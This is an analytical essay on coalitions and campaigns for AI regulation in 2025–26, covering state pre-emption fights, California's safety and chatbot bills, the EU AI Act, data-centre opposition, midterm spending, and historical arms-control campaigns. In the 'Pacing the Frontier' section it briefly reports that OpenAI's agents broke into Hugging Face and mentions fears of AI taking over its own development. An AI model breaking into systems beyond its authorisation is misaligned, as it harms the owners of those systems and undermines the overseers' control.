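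People also use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has said that superintelligence is really about whether models can deliver "product value" to businesses. People who signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration's call to prohibit superintelligence can't have meant to ban software that is useful to businesses.

In *Conflationary Alliances*, his introduction to a series of posts, Critch says he tries to build alliances on such words only where he is willing to acknowledge that people mean different things by them, and that all of those meanings deserve to be taken seriously. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute did something like this when it attached its own statement on work to the Declaration. If every member of a coalition wrote down what it would accept as safe AI, some might leave, but the members would at least discover their disagreements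 before a bill was under consideration.

### What gets dropped in a negotiation

Even when a coalition defines its terms clearly, some members may be willing to trade away another member's concern. Leicht thinks people who fear extinction are most at risk of this, and in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) he urges them not to build a popular movement.

He argues that complicated arguments about losing control of AI will draw few people into a movement, so organisers will have to appeal to worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. Those worries are likely to dominate the movement, partly because the policies safety advocates think useful change with the technology, which leaves them without a stable demand to give a crowd. A movement built to stop AI at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today, and its members might see any new demand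 as a betrayal.

Safety advocates also have no public measure of whether the risk of extinction is falling. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Leicht expects the AI safety movement to become an "everything bagel of populist commitments", and politicians to satisfy it with laws that do little to reduce the risk of extinction.

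In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht explains how safety advocates in a broad coalition could lose their priorities in a negotiation. Unions, child-safety groups and safety advocates could all oppose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws because it threatened each group's preferred proposal. They have less reason to agree on a new law. If legislators can finish a child-safety bill by cutting a clause on advanced models, the child-safety groups would have to risk their own bill to save the clause. The industry's political funds might not be able to defeat a popular bill, but they could get a clause removed if few voters know about it. The other groups might stop inviting safety advocates to meetings if the advocates' presence attracted hostile lobbyists.

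#### McCoy's reply

Alex McCoy, who blames unaccountable billionaires for most of AI's harms, calls this view "anti-politics". He told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will decide what the law contains. If safety advocates stay away, he argues, nobody will propose the clause they want. He also doubts they can match the industry's money and influence unless they ally with people who have power of their own.

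Both men could be right. McCoy shows why safety advocates need allies, but not why the allies would defend them. Suppose safety advocates working alone have a 5% chance of passing a strong law on advanced AI, while a broad coalition has a 40% chance of passing some AI law. If the clause on advanced AI has a 20% chance of surviving the negotiations, the coalition gives them an 8% chance of getting it into law, so they should join. If the clause has only a 10% chance of surviving, the coalition gives them a 4% chance, and they would do slightly better alone. The two options are equal when the clause has a 12.5% chance of surviving.

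These numbers are invented, but they show what the two men disagree about. Safety advocates can also raise the chance of survival by bargaining early. For example, they could help a union with its bill on workplace surveillance if the union publicly promises to oppose any federal law that omits inspections of advanced models. One reader replied to Transformer that safety advocates should make such trades with the populist left. He thought people trust Sanders on extinction partly because he also takes up their environmental concerns. However, the sum leaves out a drawback of weak laws. Legislators who have just passed one may feel that they have dealt with AI.

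#### A bill that safety groups rejected

The best recent example is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, presented in 2026. It would have turned the most ambitious state laws on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and given the government's AI testing centre more money. In return, it would have pre-empted many state laws on AI development.

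Leicht says in *The Flood* (2026) that prominent safety groups forcefully rejected the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the largest, ran advertisements against Trahan that didn't discuss what the bill would do for safety. They linked pre-emption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht says the groups relied on a very broad alliance against pre-emption, and most of its members would never have given up state laws in exchange for a narrow safety law. He worries that the groups will end up acting "like three labor unions in a trenchcoat".

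This does look like a coalition shaping its members' priorities, but the groups may also have been sensible to bet that new state laws and growing public concern about AI would win them better terms later. Leicht admits that he liked the draft and that it would probably have failed anyway. The advertisements are harder to defend, because a group that claims to care most about advanced AI should be able to tell voters what a 300-page bill would do about it.

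#### Spending the experts' credibility

Leicht also worries that a popular movement would damage the experts' reputation. Politicians now listen to AI safety researchers partly because the researchers seem careful and independent. If a protester said something violent or foolish, opponents could blame the whole field. Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates when the public sees the two groups as separate, but Leicht thinks shared funders would make that difficult. Politicians might also discount real public anger about AI if they learned that rich donors had paid to organise the movement.

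There is some evidence that a broad coalition can lose trust. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement and parted ways with him a little over two weeks later. Clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the language. In April 2026, police arrested a 20-year-old man over a petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house. The man had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat group, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

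But Sherman fears extinction above all, and the arrested man had written about it, so neither case shows that a movement loses credibility by admitting people who care about jobs or children. Transformer argues that organising could even reduce the danger by giving angry people something useful to do. It notes that decades of climate activism haven't led to the violence one might expect.

Leicht doesn't want safety advocates to work entirely alone. He prefers narrow organisations that each represent a particular group, and praises Encode, a youth organisation that has campaigned against AI-generated child abuse images. This approach is close to arguing each harm separately and would protect the experts' reputation. But the narrow groups would still have to decide whose clauses to defend when Congress combined their proposals in one bill.

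### Whether AI regulation is becoming a party issue

Any such bill will need votes from both parties, because most bills need 60 votes to pass the US Senate and President Trump could veto whatever passes. A campaign that voters identify with the left would therefore struggle even if Democrats controlled Congress.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) compares a safety advocate who comments on other political issues to an astronomer who warns of an asteroid and tweets about zoning in the evenings. People will wonder how worried she really is, and anyone who dislikes her views on zoning has a reason to ignore the asteroid. The essay recommends that safety organisations stay nonpartisan and look for supporters on the left and the right.

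This is good advice about housing or the Middle East, but it applies less to a campaign that lists several harms from AI. An astronomer who also warned that the asteroid's fragments could flood coastal cities would still be talking about the asteroid. Concern about jobs and children also isn't limited to one party.

Which harms and remedies a coalition chooses probably matters more than how many. The moratorium that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed could not be lifted until Congress had shared out AI's economic gains as well as made it safe. Few Republicans could support that, however much they feared AI. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has far more items and still attracted both progressives and Steve Bannon, though endorsing its spirit was much easier than voting for a bill.

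In 2026 AI divided each party at least as much as it divided Republicans from Democrats. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, opposed the White House's plan for pre-emption, while Maria Cantwell, a senior Democratic US senator, said she was open to the White House's framework. Leicht expected the Republicans Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis to campaign against the technology industry in the next presidential primaries, and left-wing Democrats to attack moderates over AI. In North Carolina and California, safety advocates opposed progressives who cared little about extinction. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development".

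However, some political money is pushing the parties apart. Innovation Council Action, a group with the blessing of Trump's AI adviser David Sacks, planned to spend more than $100 million on Republicans in the midterms, and Ocasio-Cortez asked Democrats to refuse donations from the AI industry. In *The Flood*, Leicht reports that congressional leaders encouraged members not to take a position on AI, because any race that attracted AI money became a fight about AI. He recommends many separate safety organisations, each able to speak to a different political camp, so that opponents can't attack them all as one faction.

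Those organisations would need people who believe what they say. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a left-wing campaigner looks for arguments that might interest the right but has "zero interest in pretending" to be conservative. A coalition that includes the Institute for Family Studies doesn't need him to pretend, but it has to work out what its conservative members want in return for their support.

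Many Republicans want federal law to pre-empt state AI laws. If they will vote for inspections of advanced models only in exchange for pre-emption, people who fear extinction may accept the deal, but parents and unions would lose state laws they had fought for.

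## What AI campaigns have won and lost

Congress came close to a bargain of this kind in the summer of 2025. Republican senators offered to spare state laws protecting children and artists in exchange for suspending most other state AI laws for five years. The deal collapsed, and a very broad coalition kept its state laws. That fight and six other campaigns give some evidence about which ways of arguing work.

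| Campaign | Reasons given | Who joined | Demand | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against the federal moratorium, 2025 | Children, artists, scams, discrimination | Unions, civil rights and faith groups, musicians, state officials of both parties | Let states keep their AI laws | The Senate removed the moratorium |
| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophes | AI safety groups, some AI scientists, Hollywood actors | Safety plans, audits, a way to shut models down, liability | The governor vetoed it |
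| California's SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophes | AI safety groups, Anthropic | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Law |
| California's SB 243, 2025 | Children's suicides | Bereaved parents, child-safety advocates | Safeguards on companion chatbots | Law |
| EU AI Act, 2021–26 | Many, from biased hiring to systemic risk | Groups from both AI ethics and AI safety | Separate duties for different uses and models | Law, but with its high-risk duties delayed |
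| Against data centres | Electricity bills, water, noise, tax breaks | Residents, environmental groups, local officials of both parties | Block or limit local projects | Many delays, some cancellations, 40 ballot wins in one day |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Losing control of automated AI development | Employees of AI companies, then Anthropic and OpenAI | Tools that could slow development | No binding rule |

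Seven cases are too few to show which reason wins most often, particularly as the campaigners faced different opponents and asked for very different things. Stopping a bill is also easier than passing one. If a bill has a 70% chance of surviving each of four steps (a committee, the House, the Senate and the president), it will become law only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so its opponents will usually win even though they are likely to lose at any given step. The coalition against the moratorium had this advantage, because it only needed Congress to leave state laws alone.

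Most of the laws in the table also leave companies free to develop AI as fast as they like. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety plans, and SB 243 changes how chatbots interact with users. Limits on data centres are more likely to slow AI, although most residents who want them want them for other reasons.

### How 99 senators came to vote against the moratorium

Republicans first put the moratorium into President Trump's budget bill as a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. It threatened state laws that mattered to supporters of almost every kind of AI regulation. StateScoop reports that more than 260 state legislators, from all 50 states, warned about harms ranging from deepfake scams to algorithmic discrimination, and that 40 state attorneys general wrote their own letter. Music groups wanted to keep state bans on voice clones, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US Senate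 rejects 10-year ban on state AI regulation*. Tech Policy Press reports that consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups and faith-based organisations also opposed the moratorium.

Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the Senate push for the moratorium, tried to win over his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn with exemptions. Blackburn had worked for years with parents and Tennessee's musicians, and they negotiated a five-year version that Cruz said would protect children and creative artists. Those exemptions would have done little for people worried about biased hiring software or a catastrophe.

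Blackburn then withdrew, citing "problems with the language". Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, had argued that the exemptions wouldn't work even for children. According to IAPP, she called the compromise "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation" for AI and social media. PBS reports that Cruz told reporters the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. He had an interest in saying so, but his opponents had been nervous. Common Sense Media's *Statement on U.S. Senate Vote Against 10-Year AI Safety Law Ban* says the outlook had been quite different only hours earlier.

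The final vote of 99 to 1 therefore makes the coalition look stronger than it was. After the deal failed, Cruz himself urged the Senate to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. The offer covered children and artists and nearly succeeded, which fits Leicht's warning that negotiators will satisfy the most popular members of a coalition and drop the others.

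The coalition's breadth did help in another way, because Republican senators would have found it much easier to ignore a campaign that only Democrats had joined. Cruz blamed the defeat on China, California's governor, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups. But PBS points out that he didn't mention the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed him.

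### Pre-emption without an act of Congress

Republican lawmakers tried again that November, hoping to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill, as Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). The attempt failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump acted without Congress, ordering the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

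The White House followed with a legislative framework in March 2026. In July the FTC asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who runs EPIC, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has the power to cancel a state law.

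Pressure from the White House can work without that power. In Utah, the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that combined two reasons for regulation. It would have required large developers to publish a plan for dangerous failures of their models and, if they ran popular chatbots that children might use, a plan to protect children. A state House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

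Adding child protection to a safety bill didn't save it, even in a conservative state where protecting children is a popular cause. But Republican voters didn't punish Fiefia for the bill. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

#### The FRONTIER Act

In Congress, Obernolte and Trahan first proposed a three-year freeze on state laws in the Great American AI Act, the draft that safety groups rejected. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. At a debate in December he said that "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

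Trahan and Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. One clause would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency about risks, independent audits or incident reporting. States could keep their protections for minors and their rules for companies that use AI.

Laws about catastrophic risk mostly consist of those three kinds of duty, so the bill would have replaced safety advocates' state laws with a federal version while leaving child-safety groups' state laws in place. People who argue each harm separately could count this in their favour, since legislators found it easier to exempt a familiar harm that had its own laws.

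The terms have since improved for safety advocates. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the midterms, Trahan announced that the bill would set a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help to build their successors. The safety groups that rejected the June draft were in effect betting on a better offer, and so far they have received one. But Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to the changes, and without his support the bill may never pass.

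Technology companies also have a fair complaint about separate state laws. Matt Schruers, who heads an industry association, told the December panel that some states require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. His association's estimate that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 is much less convincing. Most of that sum is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

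### What California's governor signed and vetoed

The state laws that safety advocates are defending include SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills, and both were about catastrophes such as mass casualties from a weapon designed with AI. Because the rationale hardly changed, it probably doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other.

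SB 1047 would have required much more than SB 53 does. It covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a way to shut them down and a yearly outside audit, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state's attorney general could have sued them. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents to the state, and it bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns.

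Techdirt tells the story of SB 1047 as a backlash against warnings of extinction, in which campaigners scare people into supporting strict regulation and those who listen regret it. But if fear of extinction had discredited catastrophic risk as a reason for legislation, Newsom probably wouldn't have signed another bill about it a year later. His main complaint in 2024 was that SB 1047 singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The article is more useful on the opposition. It says that academics and start-up founders formed a coalition against the bill because the strict liability rules alarmed them.

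Newsom's decisions on chatbots followed the same pattern. On 13 October 2025 he signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine, makes companies have procedures for users who mention suicide, and lets injured people sue. The same day he vetoed AB 1064, which would have kept such chatbots from children unless companies could rule out foreseeable harms like encouraging self-harm. He worried that it could amount to a ban. Common Sense Media had sponsored AB 1064 and withdrawn its support for SB 243 after amendments weakened it.

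| Main reason | Governor vetoed | Governor signed |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | SB 1047: limits on release, yearly audits, liability | SB 53: published plans and incident reports |
| Harm to children | AB 1064: no companion chatbots for children unless they are safe | SB 243: reminders, procedures for a crisis, a right to sue |

In these four cases, how much a bill demanded mattered more than whether it was about children or catastrophe. One governor's decisions can't establish a general rule, and other things changed between 2024 and 2025. After the first veto, for example, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended more transparency, which made SB 53 easier to defend. Still, the pattern suggests that a sympathetic reason may not be enough to pass a law that companies dislike.

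#### Audits and the Illinois bill

SB 53 left out the yearly audits that SB 1047 would have required. Illinois' SB 315 revives the idea of independent audits. Arnold and Toner recommended such audits in 2024 and suggested two ways the federal government could begin. It could require outside certification for at least some of the AI systems it buys, and it could supervise AI auditors through a public board, as it already does with the firms that audit companies' accounts.

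Audits require more of developers than publishing a plan does, because an outsider checks the work, but much less than a pause would. The FRONTIER Act's original clause would have stopped states from imposing new audit duties. Trahan now proposes a federal floor instead. An Illinois rule stricter than the federal one could then stand, but the question of who decides what counts as stricter remains open.

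### The EU AI Act after its delay

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and wrote it mainly around particular uses. The Act bans a few, such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people by their behaviour. It sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" uses, including software for hiring, credit and policing. During the negotiations, legislators added rules for general-purpose models, with extra requirements for the most powerful. Techdirt credits Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute with helping to push for these rules.

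In July 2026 an amending law postponed the high-risk duties. Duties for uses such as hiring had been due to start in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products will start in August 2028. The same law added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The rules for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025.

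People worried about biased hiring therefore have to wait another 16 months, even though legislators added a ban on sexual deepfakes. Legislators could do both because the Act covers each harm in separate provisions with separate starting dates. This is a disadvantage of arguing from many harms. But these separate provisions may also have protected the rest of the Act, because legislators who wanted to relieve companies could postpone one part instead of repealing the whole.

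Techdirt treats the Act as another case of extinction warnings leading to excessive rules. It quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's lead author, who came to think that "the regulatory bar maybe has been set too high". It also cites Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, which said regulation especially burdened young technology companies. But the duties that legislators postponed mostly cover hiring, credit and other present-day uses, and the Commission proposed them two years before the famous letters about extinction. Although these duties addressed concrete harms, they still faced the complaint that regulation was costing Europe too much.

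The Act may slow AI a little in Europe. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora in 2024, Sam Altman said the company couldn't yet offer it there and had to comply with regulation. Techdirt interpreted this as a reference to several European laws together. Delaying a release in Europe doesn't stop a company from training its next model in the United States.

### Local opposition to data centres

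Opponents of American data centres complain about noise, higher electricity bills, water use, property values and the loss of green space, according to Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*. Opponents on the left tend to emphasise the environment, while those on the right object to tax breaks for the companies. Of the politicians who had publicly opposed large projects in their districts, 55% were Republicans and 45% were Democrats.

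In some places, opposition to data centres continues an older campaign against polluting industry in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) traces much of the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from a facility owned by Musk's xAI. When Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, asked people about the problems in their lives, they almost always brought up utility bills and data centres, which he could discuss without mentioning superintelligence.

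#### Where the billions come from

Campaigners and journalists often say that this opposition has stalled many billions of dollars of construction. The figures look very impressive.

| Period | Value of projects blocked or delayed |
|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | $64 billion |
| April to June 2025 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | $130 billion |
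| April to June 2026 | $68 billion |

All five figures come from Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs. Fortune (2026) reported the second, *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (The Online Citizen, 2026) reported the third and fourth, and *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported the last. Because these articles repeat figures from one source, they don't make the figures more certain.

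The first report is the easiest to check because it describes each project. Its $64 billion consists of $18 billion in blocked projects and $46 billion in delayed ones. One proposal near Phoenix, by the developer Tract, accounts for $14 billion of the blocked total. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 after residents objected, and three months later announced a similar project nearby with the mayor's support. The other blocked projects total about $3.8 billion. One of them, in Virginia, has since been proposed again in a smaller form on the same site.

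More than half of the total value of delayed projects comes from one $24.7 billion project in Virginia that opponents were fighting in court. Another $3 billion comes from a project that its county had already approved, and the list includes a data centre in California that was delayed by five months. Data Center Watch warns that attributing delays only to opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape", since developers also wait for electricity, permits and money.

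Outsiders can't easily repeat this exercise for 2026. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the total of 75 projects and $130 billion, but the company sells the report that identifies them. Its customers buy information about political risk, so it has some interest in making opposition look serious, though that is no reason to think the numbers are false. The $130 billion is the announced value of projects that ran into trouble, which is very different from a cut in spending. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest firms still expected to invest $745 billion in 2026.

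#### What voters and governors did

The ballot results are better evidence of the movement's strength. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), though other outlets' counts differ slightly. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that two Ohio cities voted for outright bans by about three to one.

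Many of the other measures are modest. Some apply only to facilities that use more than 25 megawatts, and others last only a limited time, such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that already have approval. Companies that own working data centres may benefit, because they will face fewer new competitors and can charge higher rents.

New York has gone furthest among the states. In July Governor Kathy Hochul put a one-year pause on state environmental permits for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, while officials write new standards. In May, data centres requesting nearly 12 gigawatts of power were waiting for a grid connection there, according to Linklaters (2026). In Maine, a statewide ban failed by one vote in the House.

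Unlike SB 53 and SB 243, these limits could slow AI if enough places adopt them. How much they would slow it is uncertain, because a developer that one town rejects can often build in another, as Tract planned to do.

### "Pacing the Frontier" and the White House accord

The employees of AI companies who signed the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" wanted to slow AI, or at least to be able to. The only reason they gave was the danger that AI could take over its own development faster than people could keep it under control. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

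No other campaign in the table that asked for slower AI won over the companies it would have slowed. But the letter asked for tools that could slow automated development, and companies could endorse that without delaying anything. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had also given $25 million that year to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict regulation.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of their boards to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, so a company could still release a model over its auditor's objections.

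The letter may have contributed to the accord, but there are other explanations. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that July, and in September the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace. The companies also had a good reason to volunteer for light obligations while Congress was considering stricter ones. The accord offered nothing specific to people who worry about jobs or biased software, unsurprisingly, since the campaign before it had dealt only with loss of control.

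### AI in the 2026 midterms

Supporters and opponents of regulation also fought over who would write the next laws. Two networks of political action committees (PACs), which raise money for elections, spent heavily to influence AI policy. Brockman and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen back Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation. Public First wants stricter rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First's fund, Public First Action. Both networks therefore depend on people who make money from AI.

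| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

These figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which notes that two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The win rates are weak evidence of whose message was more popular, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Most of the two networks' spending also went into primaries. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

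The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who had written New York's law on advanced AI, lost in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Public First had spent $15 million supporting him, so money alone doesn't explain the result. The victory also hurt Leading the Future's fundraising. Brockman dropped a second planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI's employees protested, and the fund's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't give again.

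#### What the voters were voting on

Wiener won a seat in Congress, as did Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's original AI law. Other winners talked mostly about data centres. Sherrod Brown made them the main issue in his successful Senate campaign in Ohio and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa won the race for governor of Texas after a campaign that drew on voters' unease about data centres.

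In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia spoke of tech titans who build bunkers while warning that their own AI could cause human extinction. That line could appeal both to voters who resent billionaires and to voters who fear extinction. But Ossoff was already winning decisively, so it doesn't show that combining resentment and fear gains votes.

In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice, and two-thirds thought AI would do society more harm than good. But polls before the election hadn't ranked AI high among the issues that decide votes, and people may well call a topic important when a pollster asks about it directly. Democrats also did well almost everywhere in 2026, including in races where AI hardly came up. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes a Republican strategist who saw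 the anger about data centres as part of a larger failure to explain how the party's policies would help ordinary people.

Politicians seem to have made up their own minds about AI despite Leading the Future's spending. Ben McAdams of Utah was one of the fund's main beneficiaries, yet he called for federal guardrails and warned that AI "could also destroy our kids". In Florida the fund spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and backed state AI rules that its donors oppose. In November more than two dozen members of the House, from both parties, formed a caucus on AI safety and innovation.

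Democrats will hold 56 seats in the new Senate. They will need at least four Republicans to reach the 60 votes most bills need, and two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto by Trump. Leading the Future can therefore still stop or weaken a federal law without winning the public argument. States may move faster, since Democrats took full control of six more, according to Lau and colleagues.

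## What earlier campaigns on other issues show

Opponents of data centres won 40 local ballots in one day in November 2026. In 1982 a campaign against nuclear weapons won over ten million votes, but the United States never negotiated the agreement those voters had asked for. Campaigns on other issues are old enough to show what happened after their early victories, although none faced quite the same problem as AI.

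### The Nuclear Freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told American peace groups that they needed more unity and goals they could reach. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, she first suggested that they demand both a freeze on nuclear weapons and non-intervention in other countries. By December she had dropped the second demand. The groups already wanted the United States to stop building nuclear weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, but Forsberg proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying them, because she thought most Americans would agree to that.

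She thus turned a small package into one demand that doctors, bishops, mayors and 25 national unions supported for their own reasons. A million people marched in New York under a slogan that also included a demand for the government to "fund human needs". An organiser from a Massachusetts peace centre, interviewed in WGBH's *Nuclear Freeze at the Local Level*, said that for his group the arms race raised questions about how the United States behaved in the world generally. Voters who didn't share that wider concern could still tick "yes".

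But most of these people also feared nuclear war, so their reasons differed less than those of a union and a safety group that both want to slow AI.

#### What the votes achieved

In autumn 1982 the nuclear freeze was on the ballot in ten states and passed in nine. Nukewatch, a campaign group, says about 18 million people voted on it and 60% were in favour. In polls that year and the next, an average of 72% were in favour and 20% opposed. The White House had sent officials around the country to argue against the freeze, which may explain part of the difference between the polls and the vote. AI campaigners who rely on polls should expect to lose some of their support once opponents start campaigning.

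Congress was harder to win over. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes. It instead passed a rival version that called for a freeze only after both countries had cut their forces to equal levels. President Reagan had endorsed a similar proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

The House approved a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* reported that Reagan's supporters had amended it at the last moment so that any freeze would lapse unless the two countries reduced their weapons within a set time. The Republican Senate defeated a similar resolution. Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election easily.

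The simple demand for a "freeze" had attracted a very large coalition, but opponents could use the word too. AI companies have since used "pacing" in the same way.

#### The dispute over its effect

Wittner nevertheless thinks the campaign achieved its aims. Soon after senators announced a freeze resolution in March 1982, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. His private remarks are better evidence, since he might have made the public ones only to calm the protesters. In autumn 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons.

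Congress also became less willing to pay for new missiles. In December 1982 it held up money for the MX, a large new missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, credited the campaign with this result and wrote that no modern president had lost such a vote. But they were writing only weeks later, and Congress released money for the missile in 1983.

Other events explain much of what Wittner attributes to the campaign. In November 1981, a year before most of the referendums, Reagan offered to give up medium-range missiles in Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted to spend less on weapons because the Soviet economy was failing, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Gorbachev met Western campaigners and said their ideas had influenced him, but he also had a diplomatic reason to praise them.

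Some historians argue that Reagan took away the nuclear freeze campaign's momentum in 1983 by announcing a plan for a missile shield. The plan gave frightened voters another hope of safety. The campaign probably made Reagan more eager to negotiate, but it didn't achieve a freeze.

A coalition may find it harder to stay behind one demand on AI than on nuclear weapons, because a pause in AI training would help some members much more than others. A union, for example, might leave if somebody offered it a law on layoffs. Members of the nuclear freeze campaign had less reason to settle for something else, since a freeze would have protected a nurse and a bishop from nuclear war about equally.

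### The landmine ban

In the 1980s most governments regarded anti-personnel mines as ordinary weapons, which armies used to protect a position or steer enemy soldiers into range. Rutherford (2000) argues in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* that campaigners succeeded by turning a military question into a humanitarian one. They talked less about the military uses of mines and more about the farmers and children that mines harmed years after a war.

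They needed several years to get from there to a treaty:

- In 1980 a UN convention set weak limits on mines. Only 52 states had ratified it fifteen years later.
- In 1991 an American veterans' foundation and a German medical charity decided to campaign for a complete ban. The following year six organisations launched the International Campaign to Ban Landmines.
- In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to pass a national ban.
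- In May 1996 governments revised the UN convention but agreed only on stricter limits. Those talks worked by consensus, so any government could block a ban.
- In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate separately and sign a treaty in Ottawa the following year.
- In December 1997, 122 states signed. The treaty came into force in March 1999.

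The campaign eventually had more than 1,400 member organisations. They included Save the Children, Greenpeace and a Zen centre in Massachusetts, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A campaign to sweep away danger*. A children's charity and an environmental group would normally give different reasons for their work, but here both could point to the same victims.

The United States, Russia and China did not join the treaty banning mines. Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, notes that the idea that mines are unacceptable spread quickly anyway. Bower, in *Entrapping Gulliver*, finds that successive US administrations gradually accepted the campaigners' description of the harm and looked for alternatives to mines, though none of them endorsed the treaty.

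#### How much the humanitarian argument did

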